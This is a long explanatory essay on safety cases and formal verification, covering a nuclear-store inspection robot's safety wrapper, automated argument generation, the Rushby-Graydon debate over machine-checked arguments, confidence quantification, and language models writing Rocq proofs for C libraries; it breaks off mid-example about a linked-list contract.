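A piece of software called the safety wrapper sits between the robot's motors and whoever is steering, which may be an operator or the navigation software. It compares each reading with two thresholds, R1 and the higher R2, and chooses one of three modes:

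| Mode | When the wrapper selects it | Speed | Steering commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | At the start | Full | Passed on |
| Caution | A reading exceeds R1 | Reduced | Ignored |
| Emergency Retrieval | A reading exceeds R2 | Stopped | Ignored |

In Caution the robot continues along its planned route. Emergency Retrieval is permanent, and the robot waits where it is until someone recovers it.

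An assessor might question that last choice before looking at any proof, because the robot stops where it has just measured dangerous radiation. Its electronics stay exposed, and a person may have to go in and fetch it. Abeywickrama and colleagues call this mode an "immediate withdrawal" when they discuss what regulators expect, but the controller they analysed stops the robot instead of withdrawing it.

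### What the controller may do

The researchers described the controller in RoboChart, the diagram language used for the underwater vehicle, and analysed it with the model checker FDR4. FDR4 compares the controller with a specification, a simpler process that defines the permitted sequences of events. If the controller can produce any other sequence, FDR4 prints a counterexample.

The checks cover the order of the waypoints, the response to each radiation level, the changes of speed, the blocking of steering commands, the permanence of Emergency Retrieval and the response to a low battery. Two more general checks test whether the wrapper is deterministic, meaning that its behaviour depends only on the events so far, and whether it can get stuck. The wrapper passed both checks without timing, where FDR4 explored 209 states and 415 transitions, and with timing, where FDR4 explored 209 states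 and 624 transitions.

An assessor should read the check on radiation levels together with the check for getting stuck. After a safe reading, the radiation specification permits only the command for full speed as the next event. After a warning it permits only the command for reduced speed, and after a critical reading only the command to stop. A wrapper that did nothing would also satisfy this specification, for the same reason that the crossing with a broken signal was safe. The check for getting stuck rules out such a wrapper, because it requires that the wrapper can always do something. Since the right speed command is the only thing the wrapper may do after a reading, a wrapper that passes both checks must be ready to give that command.

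### How likely the mission is to succeed

Because FDR4 does not calculate how often things go wrong, Abeywickrama and colleagues built a second model for PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. Each move has a 1% chance of taking the robot into a forbidden zone. Otherwise, the next reading has a 90% chance of being safe, an 8% chance of being a warning and a 2% chance of being critical. A move uses 20 percentage points of battery at full speed and 10 in Caution, and the robot must abort if it has less than 30% left before a move.

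PRISM evaluates 17 properties of this model. Eleven are numerical, such as the probability of success or the expected time in Caution. The other six are either true or false, such as whether the robot is always stationary in Emergency Retrieval.

The model is small enough to work out the main probabilities by hand. Suppose the robot has to make four moves and the wrapper always reacts to a reading before the next move. The mission then succeeds if the robot avoids the forbidden zones on all four moves and gets no critical reading after the first three. The probability of this is 0.99⁴ × 0.98³, or about 90%. In about 4% of missions the robot enters a forbidden zone, and in the remaining 6% it stops in Emergency Retrieval. These figures depend on the assumed probabilities, which would need evidence from the real store.

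The printed model departs from the intended design in at least three ways:

- **The wrapper can be too late.** The navigation and the wrapper are separate modules, and nothing in the printed code forces the wrapper to act first. PRISM gives each available action an equal chance, so after a critical reading the robot is as likely to drive on as to stop. The probability of success rises to about 93%, because the robot sometimes finishes a mission that it should have abandoned.
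- **One formula does not match its description.** The description says that a warning always triggers Caution. The formula says that, with certainty, a warning reading and Caution mode will at some point occur together. Most missions never produce a warning, so even a perfect wrapper would fail.
- **A normal patrol breaks the battery limit.** Four moves at full speed leave the robot with 20%. The model checks the battery only before a move, so this counts as a success.

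The researchers offer the model as an illustration, and an engineer could correct all three points quickly. But PRISM wouldn't flag any of them as errors, and a program that copies PRISM's results into a safety case will copy these mistakes too.

### From a result to a claim

The program that does the copying is called PRISM2GSN. It works as follows:

1. An engineer saves the file that lists the properties.
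2. PRISM2GSN runs PRISM on the matching model and extracts the results from its output.
3. It writes a new argument in GSN. The top goal states that the system satisfies the properties, and the strategy is to take them one at a time.
4. Each property gets its own goal, with the formula attached as context and PRISM's result as the solution.

Suppose a survey of the store suggests that the chance of entering a forbidden zone is 2% per move instead of 1%. The engineer changes the constant, and the probability of entering a forbidden zone during a mission rises from about 4% to about 7.5%. The regenerated argument shows the new figure, so nobody has to find and retype the old one.

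The engineer does have to save the property file after changing the model, though, because PRISM2GSN, as Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it, monitors only that file. Otherwise the old argument stays in place. The program also doesn't flag the 7.5% result, because the property queries the probability without setting a limit. A developer who wants the argument to fail when the risk becomes too high has to write the limit into the property.

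Engineers link the FDR4 results to the argument by hand. They also manually add labels to each generated argument, for example to mark missing evidence or estimate the cost of repeating an analysis. An assessor should ask what happens to these labels the next time the program runs.

Many of the labels are for parts of the system that do not exist yet. The researchers plan monitors that would reopen a claim if an assumption failed during a mission or confidence in the claim fell below a set level. After a software update, another tool would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers would redo the evidence in order of cost and importance. So far the team has built only the design-time phase, which ends before the robot enters service.

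Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) automate more of the work in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*. Engineers write each requirement using sentence templates. One program turns the requirement into a formula, which FDR, PRISM or the proof assistant Isabelle then checks, and another program adds the result to the assurance case. The team tried this on four systems, including a robot that removes screws and one that delivers mail. If a requirement changes, someone must restate it using the templates, but the rest of the update can run automatically. The templates should also prevent some mismatches between a requirement and its formula, since engineers no longer write the formula.

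*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists acceptable assurance for autonomous systems in nuclear settings as an open problem.

### AdvoCATE and the inspection rover

PRISM2GSN writes its arguments for AdvoCATE, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. AdvoCATE's developers, Denney and Pai, expect a safety case to change throughout a system's life. They and their colleagues have used the tool on unmanned aircraft projects. Whenever an author saves a diagram, AdvoCATE checks its structure for circular arguments, duplicate labels and multiple top goals. It can also turn the output of some formal tools into pieces of argument. Authors can divide a large case into modules, partly to limit how far the effects of a change spread.

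Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, used AdvoCATE to bring together results from several formal tools. Their invented rover explores a square grid, visits points that are hotter than expected, avoids obstacles and returns to a charger when necessary. The researchers identified 25 hazards and wrote 28 requirements, three of them for the rover as a whole:

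| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| The rover never runs out of battery | Proved in under 20 seconds |
| The rover never hits an obstacle | Not proved for the whole rover, because the model left out the workings of its vision system |
| The rover visits every hot point it can reach | Proved in minutes for a 3×3 grid and in hours for a 4×4 grid; larger grids had not finished after several days |

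The researchers used a different tool to prove a narrower claim about obstacles, that the planner never produces a route through a location marked as an obstacle. An assessor would still need evidence that the vision system marks obstacles correctly. The accuracy of the rover's position also needs physical tests.

In the rover's argument, the claim that a requirement holds in the design depends on four smaller claims: the translation of the requirement is correct, the tool is trustworthy, the descriptions of the design in different tools agree, and the tool's result is valid. PRISM2GSN generates a place for the formula and the result, but no claim that the formula matches its description. A reviewer who had to approve such a claim would have had a good chance of spotting the faulty warning formula.

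The rover's fuller argument takes more manual work. Where no automatic check existed, people reviewed whether the designs in the various tools agreed, and they entered some of the results into AdvoCATE by hand. They would have to repeat some of this after each change. The nuclear robot's argument is easier to update, mainly because it leaves out the claims that need manual work.

### Why a small change may not stay small

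Both projects make it easier to reuse an argument after a change. In *Is Current Incremental Safety Assurance Sound?*, Cassano, Grigorova and colleagues argue that engineers already reuse arguments too readily. They consider it normal and sensible to improve a proven design in small steps, but say this does not mean that the safety evidence can be updated in the same way.

Their first reason is that safety arguments are open to rebuttal, so an assumption in one may undermine a claim in another, even if each was convincing alone. Deductive arguments don't have this problem, because conclusions that follow from two separate sets of premises still follow when the sets are combined. Their second reason is that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact, so a new part can meet its own specification and still create a hazard elsewhere.

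Their main example is the ignition switch that led General Motors to recall 2.6 million cars. A small plunger in the switch provided too little resistance, so a bump in the road could turn the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, in some cases along with the power steering, anti-lock brakes and airbags, and some of the resulting crashes were fatal.

Cassano and colleagues think the software's designers most likely assumed that a car in "accessory" mode was parked. Switching off the airbags would then make sense, because an airbag that goes off in a parked car can injure someone getting in. The new plunger made the assumption false. Anyone who re-examined only the switch would have had no reason to look at the airbags.

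In the medical example, the American regulator cleared an all-metal hip implant in 2005 because it was "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one made of metal and plastic. The manufacturer ran no clinical trials or additional tests on the new version. The metal wore away and released particles into patients' blood and tissue. Researchers later traced the implant's ancestry through 95 devices over more than fifty years.

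These examples are good evidence against assuming that a small change has small effects. They are weaker evidence against updating an explicit safety case, because Cassano and colleagues also complain that safety cases often remain implicit. Their explanation of the airbag software is also an inference. They want an explicit safety case that lets engineers trace the effects of a change through the whole system. They do not want developers to start again after every change, which they consider unaffordable in industries such as cars and medical devices.

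The nuclear robot could have the same problem. Suppose engineers add a lead shield to protect the electronics, and its weight increases the battery used by a full-speed move from 20 points to 25. After three moves the robot has 25% left, so it has to abort before the fourth. Once someone updates the constant, PRISM will show that a patrol at full speed can no longer succeed. But if the shield also blocks some of the radiation reaching the sensor, the readings will be too low and the robot may stay in Patrol where it should stop. Neither model connects the shield to the sensor, so every check of the wrapper would still pass.

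In *Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers*, Rafiq, Bishop and Watson (2026) verified two programs in a tunnel inspection robot, one that runs the mission and one that supervises safety, first separately and then together. Their models cover 29 behaviours, including responses to gas and flooding. Checking the programs together can expose conflicts between them, but only for the hazards and connections that the models contain.

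### Tracing what a change affects

Change-impact analysis identifies which parts of a safety case a change may have undermined. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a company whose industrial control software has evolved since the 1980s and contains more than a million lines of code. Engineers must analyse every change to the code before making it, using a template with questions such as how the change affects the system's general functions. The resulting reports form a crucial part of the safety case the company shows to an external assessor. However, Wei and colleagues cite a study that found people mostly managed the impact of changes by hand, sometimes with no record of what depended on what.

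*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) proposes that each item of evidence should carry a list of the documents and designs that went into it, with their version numbers. Its example is a system that warns the driver of a heavy vehicle when fuel is low. A model checker has shown that version 1.0 of the software's design cannot get into an endless loop. An engineer then merges two of the design's five parts to make version 1.1. A program would then compare the version numbers and flag the old result as out of date, but the researchers had not yet built or tested one.

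Other methods trace the effects of a change further. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that traces changes in a system's design through the safety case and marks each part for revision, rechecking or reuse. In *Checkable Safety Cases*, Cârlan, Petrișor and colleagues link claims directly to lists of hazards and requirements. If someone adds a hazard to the list, the tool warns that the argument has no claim about it. These checks don't cover claims written in ordinary prose.

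*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025) deals with families of related products, such as medical devices sold with different options. A family with *n* optional features can have up to 2ⁿ versions, too many to write a separate assurance case for each, so the researchers write a single case and label its parts with the features they apply to. An analysis of the whole family must give the same result for each version as analysing that version alone. When the family changes, the method identifies which versions have lost support for which claims. The researchers verified the core of the method with the proof assistant Lean and tried the method on a family of medical devices.

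This is a more careful form of reuse than declaring two hip implants equivalent. If the wear tests had been labelled "metal and plastic only", the claim about wear would have had no support for the all-metal version. Similarly, listing the switch's resistance to turning as an input to the airbag analysis could have exposed the ignition problem. But somebody would have had to record that connection before the change, and Cassano and colleagues argue that such connections are easy to miss.

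Tracing therefore answers part of the objection, and how much it answers depends on whether the recorded links are complete. Developers can rely less on the links by rerunning every formal check that is quick. The rover's battery proof takes less than 20 seconds, so they need not work out whether a change affects it. Change-impact analysis is more useful for deciding which physical tests and expert reviews to repeat, since those are expensive. The search for new hazards should still cover the whole robot, and for the lead shield it should include someone who knows how the radiation sensor works.

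## The dispute over checking the argument itself by machine

For the inspection robot, a program copied results into the argument, but people still had to judge whether those results were enough to show that the robot was safe. Some researchers want a machine to check that reasoning as well.

John Rushby has argued since 2010 for translating the safety argument itself into logic, so that "the system is safe" becomes a formula and a program confirms that it follows from the premises. This goes further than using a proof as evidence for one claim, as in Isabelle/SACM, which checks the proof about Tokeneer's door but leaves the argument around it in English. Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher who later joined NASA, replied that nobody had shown translating the argument to be worth the cost.

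### What Rushby would put into logic

Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, asks how confident we can be that a reviewer would notice if a sound safety case were altered slightly so that its conclusion no longer followed. He had reason to worry, because theorem provers (programs that search for proofs) had repeatedly found flaws in arguments of his own that he had thought were obviously right.

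He would leave expert judgement, past experience and the search for hazards to people, and formalise only the structure that connects them. He expects that structure to be large but simple, and therefore easy for a program to check.

His example is a control system with three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. Formal verification shows that the developers have eliminated H1, and calculations show that the other two are rare enough. The top step of the argument becomes a rule:

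*If the claim is appropriate for this system in this setting, and the system handles every hazard, then the system is safe.*

To the program, "appropriate", "handles" and "safe" are symbols without meaning. It knows only how the rules connect them.

The judgement of the reviewers enters through a special condition, which Rushby calls *good_doc*. The premise that there are only three hazards depends on a report of the hazard analysis, so he writes:

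*good_doc*(hazard report) ⇒ all hazards = {H1, H2, H3}

This rule has no effect until the reviewers are satisfied with the report and add *good_doc*(hazard report) as an axiom, a statement that the program accepts without proof. The program can then use the list of hazards to prove that the system is safe. Developers and assessors can have separate versions of the condition, so that the record shows who approved what.

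When the proof is complete, PVS, the proof assistant Rushby used, lists every axiom the proof relied on, so an assessor can see all the judgements behind the conclusion. But a reviewer can still add an axiom without opening the report, which is roughly what QinetiQ did when it signed off the Nimrod safety case.

### Removing an assumption to see what fails

An assessor who doubts an assumption can remove it and run the proof again. *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013) makes this easy by giving each premise a switch, which Rushby calls a defeater. He replaces the premise *p* with ¬*d* ⇒ *p*, meaning "if there is no defeater *d*, then *p*". The program can use *p* while *d* is false, but not once the assessor makes *d* true.

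Rushby works through an exchange between developers and reviewers of the same control system:

1. The developers prove that the system is safe because it handles all three hazards.
2. The reviewers ask what happens if H2 and H3 occur together. The developers add this as a fourth hazard, H23, with a rule that a system that handles H2 and H3 separately also handles H23. The proof succeeds.
3. The reviewers doubt the new rule and switch on its defeater. The proof fails.
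4. The developers add a second reason, that the same combination of protection systems has already worked in a similar setting. The proof succeeds.
5. The reviewers doubt that the settings are similar enough and switch on that defeater too. The proof fails.
6. The developers argue that the two reasons are sufficient together, although each has flaws. The reviewers accept this and add an axiom that the two defeaters are not both true. The proof succeeds.

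The exchange makes clear which conclusions depend on which premises, but its last step is questionable. It relies on the axiom that if the defeaters are not both true, at least one of the two reasons must be good enough by itself. The developers had argued instead that two flawed reasons are convincing together. An assessor could agree with the developers and still reject the axiom, but the program accepts any axiom the reviewers type.

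Translating the argument into logic also exposed a gap. Rushby noticed as soon as he began that a paragraph in the original English version, about how carefully the developers had built the software, did not connect properly to the hazards. He had to guess the connection. This is good evidence that formalising an argument can help, but Rushby found the gap himself while translating, before the program had checked anything.

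### Graydon's survey

In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon searched four digital libraries to find out what evidence there was for such proposals. He selected 72 papers by title and abstract and, after reading them, kept 20 that proposed formalising some or all of an assurance argument or something similar. Some proposed only precise rules for which boxes in a diagram can be connected. Eleven suggested putting at least part of the content into symbolic logic.

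Six of the 20 papers claimed or implied that checking an argument by machine justifies more confidence in its conclusion, but none gave substantial evidence for this or showed that the errors a machine could catch were a problem in practice. Graydon chose and classified the papers alone and may have missed some, but 20 papers without such evidence are enough to put the burden of proof on those who propose machine checking. He credits only Rushby with openly treating the benefit as a hypothesis that needs testing.

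Graydon also points out that managers, operators and mechanical engineers use safety arguments to decide what they can safely change, and that many of them have never studied formal logic. One team in the survey reported that some of its industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to go straight to the informal arguments. Formalising an argument makes the system less safe if readers misunderstand the formal version and make more dangerous mistakes than the checker prevents.

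### The Desert Bank

Graydon's example of what a checker misses is a three-line program in Prolog, a programming language that answers questions by deduction:

| Line of the program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `is_a(desert_bank, bank).` | The Desert Bank is a bank |
| `adjacent(bank, river).` | Banks are next to rivers |
| `adjacent(X, Y) :- is_a(X, Z), adjacent(Z, Y).` | If X is a kind of Z, and Z is next to Y, then X is next to Y |

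Suppose we ask Prolog whether the Desert Bank is next to a river. It tries the third line, with the Desert Bank as X and the river as Y, and searches for a suitable Z. The first line supplies "bank", and the second states that a bank is next to a river, so Prolog returns yes. The deduction is valid, but "bank" means a business that looks after money in the first line and the side of a river in the second.

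The deduction would have failed with a separate symbol for each meaning. Prolog cannot distinguish the two meanings because both are written with the same four letters.

The example also undermines Rushby's suggestion that reviewers can concentrate on each premise in isolation once a program has checked the reasoning. A reviewer who did that here could approve every premise, since each is true in the sense that first comes to mind. The mistake appears only when someone looks at how the argument combines the premises.

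Real cases can contain less obvious versions of the same problem. Graydon mentions measurements of a program's running time made on the false assumption that nothing interrupts it. A reviewer could approve the measurements as accurate without realising that the argument applies them to a system with many interruptions. Rushby's scheme lets authors attach documents to symbols, and these could include definitions, but someone would still have to compare the definitions.

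### Forty-five fallacies in three safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, provides the best evidence in this dispute on how often real safety arguments contain errors that a checker could catch. Two of the researchers independently reviewed three published safety cases, then agreed on which of their objections were real fallacies. The cases were for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation, and managing all of Europe's airspace as a whole.

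| Fallacy | Vertical separation | Waste store | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Omitting key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Generalising too hastily | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Assuming the whole is like its parts | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
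| **Total** | **29** | **2** | **14** | **45** |

The total somewhat exaggerates the variety of errors, because 15 of the 16 "wrong reasons" were the same faulty inference. Counting that inference once leaves 31 fallacies. The sample is also small, and two of the three cases were preliminary.

The repeated inference used evidence that did not support the claim directly above it. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements was about validity, and the other three were that various parts of the training had been specified.

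Rushby cites this study as a reason to doubt human review, and the disagreement between the reviewers supports him. In the vertical separation case, one reviewer found 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four were the same. This was partly because one reviewer stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few instances. Even so, each found two examples of misleading language, and none of the four matched.

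Graydon uses the same study to argue against formalisation, because none of the seven kinds of fallacy is strictly formal. A formal fallacy is one we can detect even after replacing all the terms with meaningless symbols. For example, "if the pump is faulty, the alarm sounds; the alarm is sounding; so the pump is faulty" is invalid whatever the words mean. The mistakes in the safety cases were about meaning. One of the airspace arguments inferred that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, and ignored what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft over to the next. A theorem prover cannot infer from symbols alone that regions interact.

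The reviewers took their definitions from a textbook that includes formal fallacies, so they were not simply ignoring them. Greenwell and colleagues left formal fallacies out of the list of 33 kinds of fallacy they later compiled for safety engineers, but only after they had finished counting.

Rushby's position still has some merit. To put the training argument into logic, the author would have to write down a rule such as "if someone has specified the training, its design is valid". The checker would accept this rule, but a human reviewer might reject it at a glance. The same step is easy to miss when it is only an arrow in a diagram. Graydon answers that formalising an argument may just turn a bad inference into a false premise. That is true, but the false premise may be easier to find. Neither side has measurements to show whether it is.

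### Assurance 2.0 as a later answer

In later work with Robin Bloomfield, of Adelard, Rushby still demands strict reasoning but no longer puts the whole argument into symbols. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the claims are written in ordinary language. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want every step to be deductive. They argue that if the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, the step is either a fallacy or missing a claim.

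Authors can use only five kinds of step:

- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim with another that implies it, for instance by moving from a design to the program that implements it.
- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise.
- **Calculation** derives a value from other values.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a test report, proof or other evidence.

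Most steps also have a side-claim, which is the condition that makes the step deductive. When an author splits a claim by hazard, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete and that the argument also covers them in combination.

Graydon had already objected that such a premise, like the one about the insulin pump's hazards, moves the uncertainty without reducing it. Bloomfield and Rushby would agree that the uncertainty remains, but they want it in a side-claim so that a reviewer knows where to look for it. This seems an advantage, as long as nobody mistakes the deductive step for evidence that the list is complete.

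They also require two separate claims for each item of evidence, one about what the developer measured and one about what the measurement means. A measurement can be correct and its interpretation wrong, as happened when American officers in the Second World War examined bombers returning from combat. The officers found about 1.7 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.1 in the engines, so it seemed natural to add armour to the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that they had only seen aircraft that survived, so the engines probably had fewer holes because aircraft hit there did not come back.

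CLARISSA, a set of tools built with colleagues at the engineering company Honeywell and the University of Texas at Dallas, checks the form of the argument. It ensures that everything connects to a single top claim and that every branch ends in something permitted, such as evidence or a stated assumption. It does not analyze what the claims mean, so the Desert Bank argument would pass its checks too, and people have to decide whether each step is deductive.

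Anyone can now attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of the argument and support it with an argument of its own. Until someone answers the doubt, CLARISSA treats the claim it affects, and every claim that depends on that one, as unsupported. If someone refutes the doubt, the claims count as supported again. If the doubt turns out to be justified, the claim normally still counts as unsupported rather than false, because a flaw in the case for a claim does not prove the opposite. Authors can keep refuted doubts in the case so that a later assessor with the same question finds the answer there.

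Some doubts will remain. The developer may leave them if the risk they pose is small, both individually and in total. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a program that scans code for errors might be acceptable, but a hundred might not. The work is finished when the developer is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

That standard is demanding, and nobody can check it mechanically. On the Nimrod, a doubt about hazard H73 would have removed the support for every claim that depended on it, but the project team could still have accepted the doubt as a small remaining risk.

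Assurance 2.0 therefore addresses Graydon's worry about readers better than his worry about meaning. A manager can read the claims, but needs some training to judge whether a step is deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby have experimented with using language models to translate claims into a form a program can analyse for meaning, but in the version of the method they describe, people do that analysis.

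### Putting a number on confidence

A deductive argument does not show how confident we should be in its conclusion. Many researchers have tried to calculate this confidence by giving each item of evidence a number and combining the numbers into one for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway tested twelve such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). For each one, they tried to reproduce its creators' example, then changed the example to see whether the method still gave a sensible answer.

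They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce, and the third had one that they could not adapt fairly. (Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that all twelve had failed, which overstates the result.)

One of the nine rates how well the evidence supports a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards:

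| Evidence | Rating for "all hazards dealt with" |
|---|---|
| Reasonable for all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
| Almost worthless for one hazard, unchanged for the rest | 0.765 |
| The same as in the row above, but with 19 of the other hazards described as one | 0.079 |

The first change barely affected the rating, though it should have caused alarm, since one uncontrolled hazard can kill someone. The rating collapsed after the second change, which altered only how the analyst described the hazards.

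Another method gave about 90% confidence that a system was safe when confidence that its hazard list was complete was 99.9%. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list's completeness to 0.1%, the method still gave 86% confidence that the system was safe. A third method used a questionnaire to judge whether a list of hazards was trustworthy. One question was whether there was information about the competence of the staff, so a long record of incompetence would count as a "yes".

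The creators offered little evidence that these methods worked. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale, and the method's ratings differed from theirs by about one point or less. The students' ratings differed from their own earlier ratings by about as much. This agreement is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same ratings to tune the method, and nobody knows whether the students' ratings were right.

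Bloomfield and Rushby think that most of these methods fail because they use one calculation both to detect bad arguments and to measure the strength of good ones. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers must first judge that the argument is sound, and only then calculate confidence. The 2024 version multiplied together the confidence in each supporting claim, so 20 claims at 95% each gave 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Deleting part of an argument also raised the calculated confidence in its conclusion. In August 2025 they stopped recommending this calculation for general use.

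Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, replaced the earlier method with several formulas. If each supporting claim covers a different part of the parent claim, the new method averages the confidence in each. If the claims are different ways of ruling out the same problem, such as testing a program and analysing its code, confidence can increase. In either case, the method multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim. For example, with 90% confidence that the developers have eliminated the listed hazards and 85% confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, the result is 76.5%. If confidence in the side-claim were only 0.1%, reviewers would reject the argument before doing this calculation.

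Averaging confidence across the supporting claims deals well with the hazard list, but less well with the way analysts divide up hazards. Suppose an argument has two supporting claims, with confidence of 95% and 50%. The average is 72.5%. If the analyst splits the first claim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to about 91%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because confidence in each of the smaller claims would be lower. That may be true when someone divides a test campaign into ten smaller ones, but not when someone divides a hazard into ten. A system that handles the whole hazard must handle every part of it, so confidence in each part cannot be lower than confidence in the whole. Giving the ten parts the same total weight as the original claim would solve the problem, but the result would then depend on weights that someone has to justify.

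The numbers given to individual items of evidence raise a similar difficulty. Assurance 2.0 has several measures of how much evidence *E* changes confidence in a claim *C*. One is the logarithm of P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*), the ratio of confidence after seeing the evidence to confidence before. Another uses odds instead of probabilities. Suppose one test raises confidence from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it from 90% to 99%. Using base-10 logarithms, the first test is much stronger by the probability measure, at 0.26 against 0.04, but the second is slightly stronger by the odds measure, at 1.04 against 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, and see some value in asking the question in different ways. But an assessor who sees only one of these figures should ask why the author chose that measure.

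They acknowledge that the absolute values of the confidence figures mean little, and recommend the calculations mainly for comparing arguments or deciding where more evidence would help most. These uses are much safer than deciding whether to approve a system. Graydon and Holloway saw no plausible justification for relying on any of the twelve methods in approval decisions without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy.

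### The experiments that could settle it

Rushby and Graydon agree on what is missing. In 2010 Rushby called experiments on whether formalisation helps the most important task for the future, and Graydon later proposed five:

- **Finding errors.** One group reviews an argument only for informal fallacies, and another reviews it for formal ones too. The researchers compare the times and count the formal fallacies that people miss.
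- **Cost.** Volunteers translate an argument into logic while the researchers time them.
- **Readership.** People from the professions that use safety arguments read one in logic or in English, and the researchers measure their speed and understanding.
- **Templates.** Volunteers fill in a standard argument with or without a tool that checks their entries, and the researchers compare the number of mistakes.
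- **Judging evidence.** Assessors decide whether an item of evidence is good enough, either by following a diagram or by removing a premise and rerunning the proof. The researchers compare how long they take and how well they agree.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper mentions practical uses of their method but reports no comparison of this kind. The user studies they discuss in 2025 mostly concern people's opinions and experiences, and few participants were enthusiastic about numerical methods. Opinions affect whether engineers will adopt a method, but they cannot show whether it catches more errors. Greenwell and colleagues planned a more direct test of their list of fallacies, in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with or without it.

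Graydon's first experiment would be more informative if it also counted informal fallacies. To carry out Rushby's thought experiment, researchers could plant both formal and informal flaws in a sound safety case. One group of reviewers would get the usual diagram, and the other would get the same argument with every rule written out and checked. If the second group found more of the informal flaws, Rushby would have an answer to Graydon's strongest objection, even though the checker had caught none of them.

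## Proofs written by language models and what the reviewer still reads

Graydon's doubts about formal arguments were partly about the effort of writing them by hand. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write long proofs about real software. A proof assistant checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. People still have to decide whether the proved statement is the one the assurance case needs.

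### From a requirement to a case

*Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Accord, a system in which language models build assurance cases for libraries written in the programming language C. A library is a set of functions for other programs to call. Each case's top claim is that the library meets its requirements. In every case the researchers tried, these included memory safety, roughly meaning that no function reads, writes or frees memory it has no right to.

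Each function has a contract. The precondition states what must be true when a program calls the function, and the postcondition states what the function then guarantees. Accord takes six steps to get from requirements to a finished case:

1. Prepare the code. A program translates the C into Clight, a simpler form of C with a precise mathematical meaning. Where the proof tools cannot handle a construct, the model first rewrites it without changing what it does.
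2. Draft the contracts in English. The model starts from the callers, so that each function promises what its callers need. It also works out in what order a program may call the functions.
3. Review the draft. People check whether the preconditions and assumptions fit the way the library is meant to be used.
4. Formalise. The model translates the approved contracts into the language of Rocq, a proof assistant. It also writes an interface protocol, a formal description of the permitted sequences of calls.
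5. Prove. The model writes proofs that each function satisfies its contract and that the contracts support the protocol. When a proof fails, the model may revise the contract and try again.
6. Confirm. People compare the final contracts and protocol with the English version they approved.

The division of labour is much the same as in Denney and Pai's pattern for Tokeneer. Rocq checks the proof that the code satisfies the contracts, and people judge whether the contracts express the requirements. The case also depends on Rocq and the translation into Clight being correct, and on a list of assumptions about outside code.

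A protocol that permitted no calls would be safe but useless, so Accord must also prove that at least one permitted sequence of calls uses every function the library offers.

### What Accord proved

Li and colleagues tried seven cases, mostly cryptographic code and standard ways of storing data:

| Code | Functions | What Accord proved | Estimated human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 10 | Memory safety | 0.17 hours |
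| Red-black tree, first version | 12 | Memory safety | 3.62 hours |
| AES encryption from the Contiki operating system | 10 | Memory safety | 0.57 hours |
| SHA-256/224 hashing | 25 | Memory safety | 7.29 hours |
| Classic McEliece encryption | 138 | Memory safety | 4.00 hours |
| ML-DSA digital signatures | 55 | Memory safety and correct results | 8.00 hours |
| Red-black tree, second version | 9 | Memory safety and correct results | 2.00 hours |

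Accord completed the proofs for all 259 functions. The proofs total about 500,000 lines, or 76 for each line of C, and took up to 2,700 hours of machine time. For ML-DSA, "correct results" means that if the signing function returns success, the signature matches the one defined in the American standard. That proof relies on several assumptions, including one about a hash function outside the verified code.

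The researchers selected the functions behind the perfect score and could not afford to repeat the runs. A comparison on the hashing code is more informative. The same language model, working as an ordinary coding agent, proved 11 of the 25 functions before it stopped. In a mode that kept it working towards the goal, it proved 19. Even those counts overstate the agent's success, because some of the contracts it had written were defective.

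Four hours to review the 138 McEliece functions is less than two minutes each, which is not long to judge a contract for encryption code. Perhaps the reviewers concentrated on the 15 functions that outside programs can call, which would allow 16 minutes for each. An assessor should ask which contracts the reviewers read.

### A correct proof of the wrong contract

The linked-list library has a function called `list_push`, which adds a value to the front of a list. Li and colleagues use it to show how a contract can be provable and still wrong. Suppose that the list contains *xs* before the call and that the program asks to add the value *v*. Two possible postconditions are:

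- **Weak:** afterwards, the list contains some sequence *ys*.
- **Strong:** afterwards, the list contains *v* followed by *xs*.

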